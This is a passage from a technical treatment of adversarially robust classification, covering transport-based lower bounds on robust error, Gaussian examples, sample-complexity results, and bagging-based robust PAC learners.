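For general distributions, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, by which T_ε equals the largest value of D₁(A) − D₀(A²ᵋ) over closed sets A. Here D₁(A) is the probability of A under D₁, and A²ᵋ is the set of points within 2ε of A. For a set A that attains this maximum, let the classifier answer 1 at every point within ε of A. It never incurs the loss on inputs from D₁ that lie in A, and it incurs the loss on inputs from D₀ only if they lie within 2ε of A. Its two robust errors therefore sum to at most 1 − T_ε, and the matching argument shows that no classifier can do better.

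At ε = 0, only identical points count as a match, and T₀ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D₀ and D₁ give to the same event. The formula then gives the Bayes error, the lowest ordinary error any classifier can achieve. For the cartons that break the rule one time in ten, T₀ = 0.8 and the Bayes error is 0.1, as we found before.

R_ε reaches ½ when some coupling pairs every input from D₀ with one from D₁ at most 2ε away. On a line, this happens when each percentile of D₀ is within 2ε of the same percentile of D₁. R_ε can be 0 only if the two distributions occupy regions at least 2ε apart. For positive ε, T_ε does not behave like a distance. If three distributions always produce 0, 2ε and 4ε respectively, an adversary can make the middle one indistinguishable from either of the others, but a classifier can tell the outer two apart perfectly.

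The formula averages over the two classes, while an (ε, δ)-robust classifier must keep the error on each class within δ. Since the best classifier's errors on the two classes add up to 2R_ε, the smallest possible δ lies between R_ε and 2R_ε. It equals 2R_ε if D₀ and D₁ always produce the same single point, because every classifier is then always wrong on one class. When one class is more common, some of it stays unmatched. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends the formula to that case.

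### Two Gaussians

Let D₀ and D₁ be spherical Gaussians with unit variance, in any number of dimensions, whose means lie on opposite sides of the origin at Euclidean distance 3 from it. The natural classifier chooses the label of the nearer mean. An input's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side, is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The classifier's robust error on each class is therefore Q(3 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

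To show that no classifier does better, we move both distributions towards the origin by ε. Their means are now 3 − ε from the origin, and a share 2Q(3 − ε) of each distribution overlaps with the other. Every point in the overlap comes from an input of D₀ and an input of D₁ that were 2ε apart, so matching these inputs adds nothing to T_ε. So T_ε is at most 1 − 2Q(3 − ε), and R_ε is at least Q(3 − ε).

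| Radius ε | Share matched within 2ε | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

When ε exceeds 3, the halfway boundary has a higher robust error than a classifier that always answers 1. At ε = 4, the boundary's robust error is 0.84 on each class, while the constant classifier's averages 0.5. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, notes that for two such Gaussians on a line, the best classifier is essentially unique only when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

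In this example one classifier is best at every radius up to 3, but that is unusual. Suppose instead that D₀ and D₁ are Gaussians on a line, both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Without an adversary, the best classifier outputs 1 outside the interval from −1.36 to 1.36. At ε = 0.5, Pydi and Jog's condition puts the best boundary at ±2.35, where the average robust error is 0.46. With the original boundary the error would be 0.52, which is worse than ignoring the input.

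The best classifier also changes when the norm that limits the adversary does not suit the shape of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem for two Gaussians with a shared covariance and any norm. If the variance is 1 in every direction and the adversary is limited by the maximum norm, the most damaging shift moves every entry of the mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Let ε = 0.1, and let the mean of D₁ have one entry of 3 and 900 entries of 0.1, with the mean of D₀ its negative.

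| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every entry by its mean (best at ε = 0) | 0.00001 | 0.020 |
| Uses only the large entry (best at ε = 0.1) | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |

Together the 900 small entries carry as much information as the large one, but the adversary can erase all of them. Relying on them lowers a classifier's ordinary error but raises its robust error, so no classifier minimises both for this pair of distributions.

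### Do robust classifiers exist for images?

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of classes from three image datasets, including handwritten 3s and 7s and two CIFAR-10 classes. They took 2,000 training images from each class, measured the distance between every two images with different labels, and computed the largest matching among pairs within 2ε of each other. In the maximum norm, the lower bounds were of little interest because the classes were so well separated. In the Euclidean norm, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the radius. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of about 1.5, although the classes could still be told apart much better than by chance.

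So the absence of a robust classifier does not explain the networks' failures on those images. The result is weaker evidence about new images, because a classifier chosen to suit 4,000 particular images can memorise them. The lowest robust error on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest on the distribution it came from. In high dimension it can be much lower, because sampled images lie far apart even where the classes' distributions overlap.

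In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) studied how such estimates vary from sample to sample. They proved that, under conditions on the cost of moving points and on the distributions, the estimate's fluctuations around its own average are approximately normal for large samples. They had to smooth the data first to get a similar result centred on the true value. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the transport bounds to more than two classes.

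Fawzi and colleagues give the main theoretical argument that no robust classifier exists, which Bubeck and colleagues summarise. Suppose a function g produces images from a list r of d independent Gaussian numbers, whose Euclidean norm is typically about √d. Because Gaussian probability concentrates near the boundary of any large region, changes to r of constant size can defeat any classifier. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the corresponding change to the image is at most of order L. Bubeck and colleagues object that people classify images robustly with few errors, which suggests that, for real images, L is too large for the bound to be restrictive.

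### Learning when there are finitely many candidates

Now suppose that a task is (ε, δ)-robustly feasible, and that a finite set F contains an (ε, δ)-robust classifier for every pair in the family. Theorem 3.1 of Bubeck and colleagues states that the task is (ε, δ + δ′)-robustly learnable, for any δ′ > 0, with a number of samples per class of order

(δ + δ′)/δ′² × log|F|,

where |F| is the number of classifiers in F.

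The learner uses robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM). For each classifier in F, it computes the fraction of D₀ samples and the fraction of D₁ samples on which the classifier incurs the robust loss. The classifier's score is the larger fraction, and the learner outputs the classifier with the lowest score. The following version of the proof makes the constant explicit.

1. Let f* be a classifier in F that is (ε, δ)-robust for the true pair. On either class, a Chernoff bound shows that the share of the n samples on which f* incurs the loss reaches δ + δ′/2 with probability at most q = exp(−nδ′²/(8(δ + δ′))).
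2. Call a classifier bad if its robust error is above δ + δ′ on at least one class. On that class, its share is δ + δ′/2 or less with probability at most q, again by a Chernoff bound.
3. There are at most |F| − 1 bad classifiers, and f* has two classes to check. The probability that any of these unlucky events occurs is therefore at most (|F| + 1)q.
4. If none occurs, f* scores below δ + δ′/2 and every bad classifier scores above it. The learner's choice is then not bad, so its robust error is at most δ + δ′ on each class.

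The failure probability (|F| + 1)q is at most 1/3 once n reaches 8(δ + δ′)/δ′² × ln(3|F| + 3). For δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.04 and |F| = 2¹⁰⁰, this bound gives about 17,600 samples per class, while the formula without constants gives about 2,200. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 170 samples per class to the explicit bound.

Neither bound contains the radius ε. Once ε is fixed, each classifier has a loss of 0 or 1 at each input, and the average of n such values approaches its mean equally fast whatever the radius. The proof would work for any perturbation set. A larger ε can still raise the smallest feasible δ or require a different F. The theorem also does not limit running time, and trying 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers one by one is infeasible.

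When δ = 0, the number of samples grows with 1/δ′, as in realizable PAC learning. When δ is much larger than δ′, it grows with δ/δ′², which resembles the agnostic rate.

The extra δ′ is sometimes unavoidable. For example, the shifted intervals at ε = 1 are feasible at δ = 0, but no learner reaches an error of exactly 0. The assumption that F is finite also matters. In the earlier task with pairs of disjoint sets of whole numbers, every pair has a perfect robust classifier at ε = 0.4, but no fixed number of samples is enough for the whole family. So the existence of a robust classifier implies learnability only if something limits the size of the family.

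### Infinite families

If the shift s of the intervals can be any number from 0 to 10, no finite F contains a perfect classifier for every pair at ε = 1. But pairs with nearly equal shifts can share a classifier if we accept a slightly higher error. We can therefore choose finitely many pairs so that every pair in the family is close to at least one of them, and let F contain one robust classifier for each chosen pair. The smallest number of pairs we can choose this way is called a covering number.

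Theorem 3.3 measures closeness by total variation distance. A classifier's robust error is the probability that the distribution assigns to a fixed set of inputs, so replacing the distribution with one at distance δ′ changes the error by at most δ′. Robust ERM adds another δ′, so the task is (ε, δ + 2δ′)-robustly learnable, with the covering number at distance δ′ in place of |F|.

Shifting an interval of length 1 by a small amount h changes its distribution by h in total variation, so with δ′ = 0.04, 125 pairs cover all shifts from 0 to 10. At ε = 1, the theorem's bound is about 120 samples per class, ignoring constants, for an error level of 0.08. The earlier threshold learner needs only 11. If s can be any real number, the covering number is infinite and the theorem gives no bound, but the threshold learner still needs only 11 samples. A finite covering number is therefore sufficient for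 learning but not necessary.

Total variation can also be too strict. Suppose D₀ always produces the number s and D₁ always produces s + 2, with s between 0 and 10. Any two different values of s, even a millionth apart, give distributions at the maximum distance of 1, so no finite set of pairs covers the family.

Theorem 3.5 handles such cases with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within distance ε′ if we can turn one into the other without moving any point further than ε′. If x is within ε′ of x̃, a classifier that withstands changes of size ε at x̃ withstands changes of the smaller size ε − ε′ at x, because the ball of radius ε − ε′ around x lies inside the ball of radius ε around x̃. With ε′ = 0.1, 50 pairs cover the family of single points.

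The theorem allows a small share of the probability to move anywhere and, at the same time, all of it to move a little. The task is then (ε − ε′, δ + 2δ′)-robustly learnable, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of the combined covering number.

This version applies to data from neural generative models, which turn a list of random Gaussian numbers into an input such as an image. Lemma 3.7 considers networks with m weights, each between −B and B, arranged in ℓ layers of at most d units. If each class distribution is within ∞-Wasserstein distance a of some such network's output distribution, then for any small b, the logarithm of the covering number at distances a + b (Wasserstein) and b (total variation) is at most of order

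mℓ log(dB/b).

The proof rounds every weight to a grid. A small change to one weight can grow by a factor of up to about dB in each layer, so the grid spacing has to shrink exponentially with ℓ. The logarithm of the number of grid points therefore grows only in proportion to mℓ, up to the logarithmic factor. Very large Gaussian inputs could still produce big differences, but they are rare enough to be included in the share b that may move anywhere.

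The proof needs a small repair, because the rounded networks' distributions need not belong to the family and so may have no robust classifiers. We can instead use one nearby pair from the family for each rounded pair that has one. This doubles the loss of radius to 2(a + b) and adds at most 2b to the error. The result is useful only if a, the error of the generative model, is well below ε.

"Few samples" here means polynomially many. For a network with a million weights in 10 layers, d = 3,072, B = 1, δ = 0.01 and δ′ = b = 0.04, the bound is about 3.5 billion samples per class, ignoring constant factors. That is more than ten times the 300 million generated images in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment. The figure is only an upper bound, so real tasks may need far fewer samples.

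### A task where robustness needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a task that a learner can solve from one example without an adversary, but not from one example with an adversary. D₁ and D₀ are spherical Gaussians with means θ and −θ, where θ is unknown and has length √d. Their standard deviation σ is of order d^(1/4). The adversary's perturbations are bounded in the maximum norm.

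The learner reverses the sign of the examples with label 0, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With d = 1,000,000, σ = 20, and every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1, the noise in each weight after a single example is typically twenty times as large as the signal. This noise mostly cancels over the million entries, so the ordinary error is about 0.6%.

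An adversary prevents the noise from cancelling. With ε = 0.25, it can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 4 million. The average score of a correct answer is about 1 million, so the robust error is almost 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the adversary can't lower the score as much. The robust error falls to about 17% with 20 examples and to about 0.06% with 30.

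The adversary's effect per entry is about εσ/√n, compared with a signal of 1, so n has to be of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼; for smaller ε, one example is enough.

They also prove that no learner can succeed with fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples, whatever classifier it outputs and however long it runs. Suppose that θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Given the examples, new inputs with label 1 follow a Gaussian centred on an estimate z, and those with label 0 follow one centred on −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract z from inputs with label 1 and add it to inputs with label 0. The two distributions then coincide, and every classifier has an average robust error of at least ½. We used the same shift for the two Gaussians above, but here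 it applies to the distributions of new inputs given the examples, rather than to D₀ and D₁ themselves.

In the example with a million dimensions, this argument shows that any learner with one training example has an expected robust error of at least 0.28. With two training examples, it gives a lower bound close to zero, because the largest of a million entries is very likely to exceed ε. Bhagoji and colleagues removed the log d gap between the upper and lower bounds by computing the exact lowest error for every n.

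The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues' other model resembles black-and-white images. Every entry is 1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But one example is enough for robust learning if the classifier first replaces every entry by its sign, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar thresholding step to networks for handwritten digits greatly reduced the number of images they needed to learn robustly. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

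### How much data is too much?

Bubeck and colleagues replied that the hard Gaussian task is essentially a set of 2ᵈ possible distributions, so Theorem 3.1 with |F| = 2ᵈ gives a robust learner that needs O(d) samples. For this task, that bound is weaker than the one Schmidt and colleagues had already proved, since averaging needs only order √d samples. But the argument is more general, because it uses only the number of candidate distributions and no other property of Gaussians.

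The two results are compatible, and they address different versions of the "too much training data" hypothesis. Schmidt and colleagues proved, for a simple task, that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Their task does not support the stronger version, that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Theorem 3.1 rules out that version for every robustly feasible task with at most exponentially many candidates, provided we accept a small increase in δ.

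That condition on the number of candidates is essential. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap can exceed √d, and for arbitrary families we can make it as large as we like. Let D₀ produce points (0, j), with j uniform on an unknown set of N of the numbers from 1 to 2N, and let D₁ produce points (0.1, j), with j uniform on the other N. An ordinary learner needs no samples, because the first coordinate determines the label. At ε = 0.4 in the maximum norm, the adversary can hide the first coordinate but cannot change one j into another. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists, but learning which numbers belong to which class takes order N samples. Here log|F| is also of order N, so Theorem 3.1 gives the right order.

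Such gaps do not conflict with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result that robustness adds at most a constant factor for a given VC dimension, because that result compares worst cases over all distributions.

Experiments can test whether real images resemble the Gaussian task. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it withstood attacks on almost all of its training images, but its accuracy on new images under attack was only 47%. On unaltered new images it was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On a larger collection of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

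The additional images may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one measuring ordinary accuracy and the other measuring how often a perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Only the accuracy part depends on labels, so a learner can reduce the other part with unlabelled images. The paper's training method, which uses this split, improved robust accuracy on new images for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

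## Does every PAC-learnable class stay learnable when ε is positive?

Every PAC-learnable class stays learnable when ε is positive, as long as the learner may output a classifier from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension v is robustly learnable under every perturbation set. They also showed that a learner restricted to the class can fail however many examples it receives. Their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with v, but two papers from August and September 2026 reduced it to the bound for ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor.

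### Robust PAC learning

The definition starts from a class F and a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. The learner receives m labelled examples from an unknown distribution D. For every α and β between 0 and 1, there must be a number m, the same for every D, with which the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Success depends on the setting:

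- In the realizable setting, some member of F has a robust error of 0 on D, and the learner's classifier must have a robust error of at most α.
- In the agnostic setting, D can be any distribution, and the robust error must be at most R* + α, where R* is the lowest robust error in F.

Unlike Definition 2.3, this definition specifies a hypothesis class, measures error relative to the best hypothesis in that class, and requires the learner to reach any desired accuracy. If U(x) contains only x, both settings become ordinary PAC learning.

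For some classes, robust learning reduces to ordinary learning. One example is the class of classifiers that output 1 at or above a threshold t, with U(x) the interval from x − ε to x + ε. Whatever t is, the most damaging change lowers an input with label 1 by ε and raises an input with label 0 by ε. We can shift every training example this way and run ordinary ERM. So the 106 examples that were enough without an adversary at α = 0.05 and β = 0.01 are enough at every radius ε.

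This trick works only if the most damaging change is the same for every classifier in the class. Montasser and colleagues built a class in which that change is different for every classifier.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Suppose k inputs all have label 1 and are far enough apart that their balls of radius ε do not overlap. For each subset b of these inputs, the class contains a classifier f_b that outputs 0 at one point in the ball around each input in b, and 1 everywhere else. The points where f_b outputs 0 are never the k inputs themselves, so f_b labels all k inputs correctly. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point.

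The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two different classifiers that output 0 at the first point, and the class has at most one. But f_b incurs the robust loss at exactly the inputs in b, so the class produces all 2ᵏ patterns of robust loss on the k inputs. In ordinary learning, a small VC dimension guarantees that a classifier with no mistakes on a large sample has a low error. That guarantee depends on the number of loss patterns being small, so it does not apply to the robust loss here.

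The smallest case has inputs at 1, 2 and 3, with ε = 0.4. We keep only three classifiers: f₁ outputs 0 only at 1.1, f₂ only at 2.1 and f₃ only at 3.1. D produces two of the three inputs, each with probability 1/2. If these are 1 and 2, f₃ has a robust error of 0. A learner that has seen one example, at input 1, can rule out f₁ but cannot tell whether the other input is 2 or 3. If it must output a member of the class, it has to guess between f₂ and f₃. A wrong guess gives a robust error of 1/2, so its expected robust error is 1/4.

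The same argument works for a sample of any size m. We take 3m inputs and keep the classifiers with exactly m hidden mistakes. We then choose 2m of the inputs at random and let D be uniform on them.

1. One member of the class has all its hidden mistakes near the m inputs that D never produces. Its robust error is 0.
2. The sample contains at most m of D's 2m inputs. Each input outside the sample belongs to D with probability at least 1/2.
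3. A proper learner must output a classifier with m hidden mistakes. Wherever they are, on average at least m/2 of them are near inputs that D produces. The expected robust error is therefore at least (m/2)/2m = 1/4.
4. A quantity between 0 and 1 whose average is at least 1/4 exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

So for every proper learner there is a distribution D on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

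This class depends on m, so a proper learner would succeed on it with a larger sample. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined the classes for all m into one. They placed each class on its own group of inputs and had its members output 0 on every other group. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly.

An improper learner can succeed on the class for a single m simply by answering 1 everywhere. The majority vote of any three different members also answers 1 everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point.

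### How common is the failure?

Nobody would choose this class in practice, but the failure also occurs with familiar classifiers. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance W of the origin, with the same constants, 1/7 and 1/8. Every such classifier outputs 1 somewhere on a sphere centred at the origin with radius slightly larger than W. The proof divides that sphere into many regions and builds the perturbation sets from them, so that a classifier that outputs 1 in any region makes a robust mistake on m of the 3m inputs.

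These perturbation sets, like the hidden mistakes, are artificial. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when U(x) is a ball of fixed radius, robust ERM learns linear classifiers from about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. Proper learning also works when every U(x) has at most k points, because the VC dimension of the robust losses is then at most of order v log k. Montasser and colleagues point out that a factor of log k is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners. Whether a proper learner can succeed therefore depends on both the class and the perturbation set.

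In tolerant robust learning, the learner must withstand changes of size ε, but its error is compared with the class's best error at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)ε. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) proved that proper learners can still fail when v = 1, but that a learner succeeds if it runs robust ERM once and replaces each answer with the majority answer in a small region around the point.

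### The first improper learner

The 2019 learner also takes a vote. Its sample bound uses the dual VC dimension v*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers in the VC dimension. v* is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose answers form every possible combination as the input varies. For thresholds, v* = 1, because two thresholds t < t′ can give an input the answers 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, but never 0 and 1.

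For linear classifiers, v* is about the same as v, but for some classes it reaches its maximum of 2^(v+1) − 1.

The 2019 learner works as follows:

1. Run robust ERM on every small group of training examples, each containing a number of examples of order v.
2. Treat every perturbation of every training input as a data point with that input's label. However we weight these points, one of the classifiers from step 1 is wrong on less than a third of the total weight.
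3. Use boosting, a standard method for combining weak classifiers, to select a list of classifiers of which at least 5/9 are right at each of these points.
4. Keep a random selection of order v* from the list. With enough of them, the majority is still right at every point.

The resulting vote makes no robust mistakes on the sample, and about v × v* of the training examples determine it, which limits overfitting. If a classifier with a robust error above α depends on only k examples, it makes no robust mistakes on the other m − k with probability at most (1 − α)^(m−k), and there are at most mᵏ ways to choose the k examples. This learner therefore needs on the order of v × v*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. For v = 10, v* can be 2,047, which makes v × v* equal to 20,470.

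Montasser and colleagues asked whether a bound linear in v was possible. It took seven years to find out.

### Why a vote succeeds where each voter fails

Montasser answered the question in August 2026 with a much simpler learner. It makes many new samples by drawing at random, with replacement, from an initial part of the training data whose length is also random. It runs robust ERM on each of these samples and takes a majority vote. This is bagging, a common technique from the 1990s, with robust ERM in place of an ordinary learner. In the realizable setting, its robust error is at most of order

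(v + log(1/β))/m

with probability at least 1 − β. This is the best possible rate for ordinary PAC learning.

It works because of the same trick as with thresholds. Suppose we choose one substitute φ(x) from U(x) for every input x before drawing any sample. A classifier from robust ERM is right at every perturbation of its training inputs, including their substitutes. Since the substitutes are fixed in advance, classifying them is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most v. The classifier's average error on them is therefore at most of order v/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

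This is true for any choice of substitutes, including the most harmful one. For each x, let φ(x) be the point in U(x) that robust ERM is most likely to get wrong when trained on a random sample. Even at φ(x), the chance of a mistake is small for most inputs x. If we train many classifiers on separate samples, for most inputs x each point in U(x) is misclassified by only a small share of them.

An adversary facing one classifier can inspect it and look for its mistake. In the class with hidden mistakes, this works on at least a quarter of inputs on average. To defeat the vote, the adversary needs a single point where at least half of the voters are wrong, so finding a different mistake for each voter doesn't help.

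### Counting the mistakes

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a second proof, found independently. Their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the m training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting 2ᵐ classifiers. They call this binomial bagging, since it is equivalent to training each classifier on a random subset that includes each example with probability 1/2.

To judge the vote, we leave out one example at a time, train on the other m − 1, and check whether the vote incurs the robust loss on the one left out. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that if some member of the class has no robust loss on the whole sample, the vote incurs the loss on at most 60v of the m left-out examples.

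Let q be the number of examples i for which the vote gets some point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) wrong, where xᵢ is the input of example i. For a subset A of the examples, let f_A be the classifier that robust ERM returns for A.

1. Half of all subsets leave out example i, and these are the voters when we leave it out. At least half of them are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ.
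2. Averaged over all subsets, f_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. No classifier is wrong at more than q of them, so at least 1/16 of all subsets must give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.
3. For each of these subsets, note at which of the q points f_A is wrong. Because the class has VC dimension v, Sauer's lemma limits the number of different patterns to (eq/v)^v when q is at least v. At least one pattern with q/5 or more mistakes must therefore come from 2ᵐ/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets or more.
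4. If A contains example i, then f_A is right at zᵢ, because robust ERM fits every perturbation of its training inputs. So every subset that gives this pattern must leave out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do.
5. Comparing the last two steps gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be too large.

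At q = 60v and v = 1, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q and v, which gives the bound of 60v.

The proof needs only one bad point for each of the q examples, so it does not depend on the size or shape of U(x). The VC dimension limits how many ways the classifiers can label q points.

An example left out at random is equivalent to a new one, so the expected robust error of the vote after m − 1 examples is at most 60v/m. For v = 1, this bound is 0.05 after 1,199 examples. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − β, Hanneke and Shaeiri compute the vote for each initial part of the sample from about m/4 to m − 1 examples, then take a majority of these votes. This requires on the order of (v + log(1/β))/α examples, the same as in Montasser's result.

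### When no member of the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, step 4 of the counting proof fails. Robust ERM may be unable to fit every training example robustly, so keeping an example no longer guarantees a right answer at zᵢ. Montasser handled this setting with a reduction from the 2019 paper. The reduction finds the largest part of the sample that some member of the class fits robustly, then learns from that part. This worsens the bound by a factor of log² m.

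Hanneke and Shaeiri removed that factor. Their learner computes the share of voters that output 1 at each point and answers 1 when that share reaches a threshold. It uses the last third of the sample to choose the threshold instead of fixing it at one half. The learner then needs on the order of (v + log(1/β))/α² examples, as in ordinary agnostic learning.

In the full bound, which is more precise, the robust error is at most R* plus a constant times (√(R* · B) + B), where B = (v + log(1/β))/m. When R* = 0, this is the realizable rate. When R* = 0.01 and B = 0.0001, the excess over R* is about 0.001 before multiplying by the constant, compared with 0.01 for the general agnostic bound, √B.

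No bound that holds for every perturbation set can have a better rate, because when U(x) = {x} the problem is ordinary PAC learning, which already needs this many examples.

### The number of calls to robust ERM

A vote of 2ᵐ classifiers is impossible to compute for any realistic m, so both papers use a random selection of voters. The selection has to reproduce the full vote at every point simultaneously, because the adversary can choose any point. A selection of order v* is enough, where v* is the dual VC dimension.

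| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | Calls to robust ERM, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | v v*/α, with extra log factors | v v*/α², with extra log factors | mᵛ |
| Montasser, August 2026 | (v + log(1/β))/α | (v + log(1/β))/α², with extra log factors | v* + log(1/β) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | (v + log(1/β))/α | (v + log(1/β))/α² | m(v* + log(m/β)) |

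All entries omit constant factors. The calls in the two 2026 learners are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas boosting must run one round at a time.

Montasser notes that in ordinary PAC learning, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal. He proved that in robust learning, no fixed number of calls is enough for every class. For every v there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 in which a learner that makes fewer than v* calls can fail, even if it may output any classifier. However many examples it has, its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution that has a perfect classifier in the class.

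A large class with v = 1 shows why. At each input, either all its classifiers agree or exactly one differs from the rest, and every such pattern occurs at some input. Any three classifiers therefore produce all eight combinations of answers across the inputs, but four never split two against two, so v* = 3.

Suppose two calls have returned f₁ and f₂. There is an input p at which only f₁ answers 0, and an input p′ at which only f₂ answers 1. At both inputs f₁ answers 0 and f₂ answers 1, so the learner cannot use their answers to tell p from p′. But every other member of the class answers 1 at p and 0 at p′. If the perfect classifier is one of those, the learner needs to answer differently at the two inputs and can only guess which is which. With a third classifier, the learner could take the majority answer of the three, which is right at both inputs.

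The lower bound assumes that the learner can access the class only through calls to robust ERM. A learner with direct access to the class might do better. For linear classifiers the number of calls is modest, because v* is about equal to v. In the worst case, though, the number of calls now depends exponentially on v, as the number of examples did before.

In some classes, a single member can also replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of a class, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite list of members, some member of the class agrees with the list's majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the list disagree with it. If k is finite, a proper learner succeeds with on the order of (k v log k + log(1/β))/α examples. No finite k works for the combined class with hidden mistakes, because at every point at most one of the members for a given m disagrees with their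 majority, but each of them has hidden mistakes that the majority does not.

### How this fits with the negative results

Two negative results from earlier sections do not contradict a constant-factor overhead. The first, Gourdeau and colleagues' one-bit impossibility result on the Boolean cube, depends on the error-region loss, as Gourdeau notes. Under that loss, the learner cannot infer the correct answers at an input's perturbations from the input's label, so it cannot carry out robust ERM. Step 4 of the counting proof also fails, because it requires that keeping an example in the sample guarantee a correct answer at each of its perturbations.

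The positive theorem also guarantees little for the classes in those proofs. For example, dictators are parity functions of a single bit, so each has a corrupted-instance error of 1 at ε = 1. The agnostic guarantee is then a robust error of at most 1 + α, which every classifier meets.

The other result comes from Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task, where robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. With a million dimensions, 30 examples were enough even against an adversary. Linear classifiers through the origin have v = d, so the worst-case bound for either kind of learning is at least on the order of a million examples. The Gaussian task is therefore far easier than the worst case, with or without an adversary. The adversary removes part of that advantage, which the theorem allows because it only rules out needing more examples than the worst case.

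The theorem also assumes a fixed class, but robustness may require a larger one. In the earlier task with points (0, j) and (0.1, j), thresholds on the first coordinate are enough without an adversary, and they have v = 1. At ε = 0.4, a robust classifier has to use j instead, and the class of all ways to split the 2N values of j into two halves has v = N. For either class, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. But the adversary forces us to switch from the first class to the second, which raises the number of examples from a constant to order N.

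So requiring robustness doesn't increase the worst-case rate for a given class, but a designer who wants a robust classifier may still need more data than before.

### A fixed class and a fixed perturbation set

The 2026 bounds hold for every perturbation set, so they can be far too loose for a particular one. In the extreme case, the adversary can replace any input with any other. Then only the two constant classifiers can have a robust error below 1. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible function and v is infinite.

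Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a more natural example. Inputs have infinitely many features, the class consists of linear classifiers, and the adversary can corrupt all but d features. The VC dimension is again infinite, but a learner can ignore the features the adversary controls and learn from on the order of d examples.

The same paper shows that bagging cannot be the best method for every such pair. Suppose there are 3m pairs of inputs, each with one input labelled 1 and one labelled 0, with a third point between the two. The adversary can reach the middle point from only one of the two inputs, and which one varies from pair to pair. Every classifier in the class labels the inputs in every pair correctly, and the class includes every way of labelling the middle points. A learner given the perturbation sets can label every middle point correctly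 without any examples.

Some learners, such as robust ERM and bagging, see only the perturbation sets of their training inputs. A sample of m examples leaves at least two thirds of the pairs unseen, and such a learner has to guess the label of the middle point for each of them. Each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong guess causes a robust mistake on one of the pair's two inputs. The learner's expected robust error is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6 for every m.

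In 2022 Montasser and colleagues also found a quantity that determines, for each class and perturbation set, whether robust learning is possible. The quantity is based on a graph in which each node is a set of n labelled examples that some member of the class fits robustly. Two nodes are joined if they share all but one example and the two remaining examples have different labels and overlapping perturbation sets. An adversary can turn either of these two examples into the same point z, so a learner that has seen the other n − 1 examples has to pick one label for z and be wrong in the other case.

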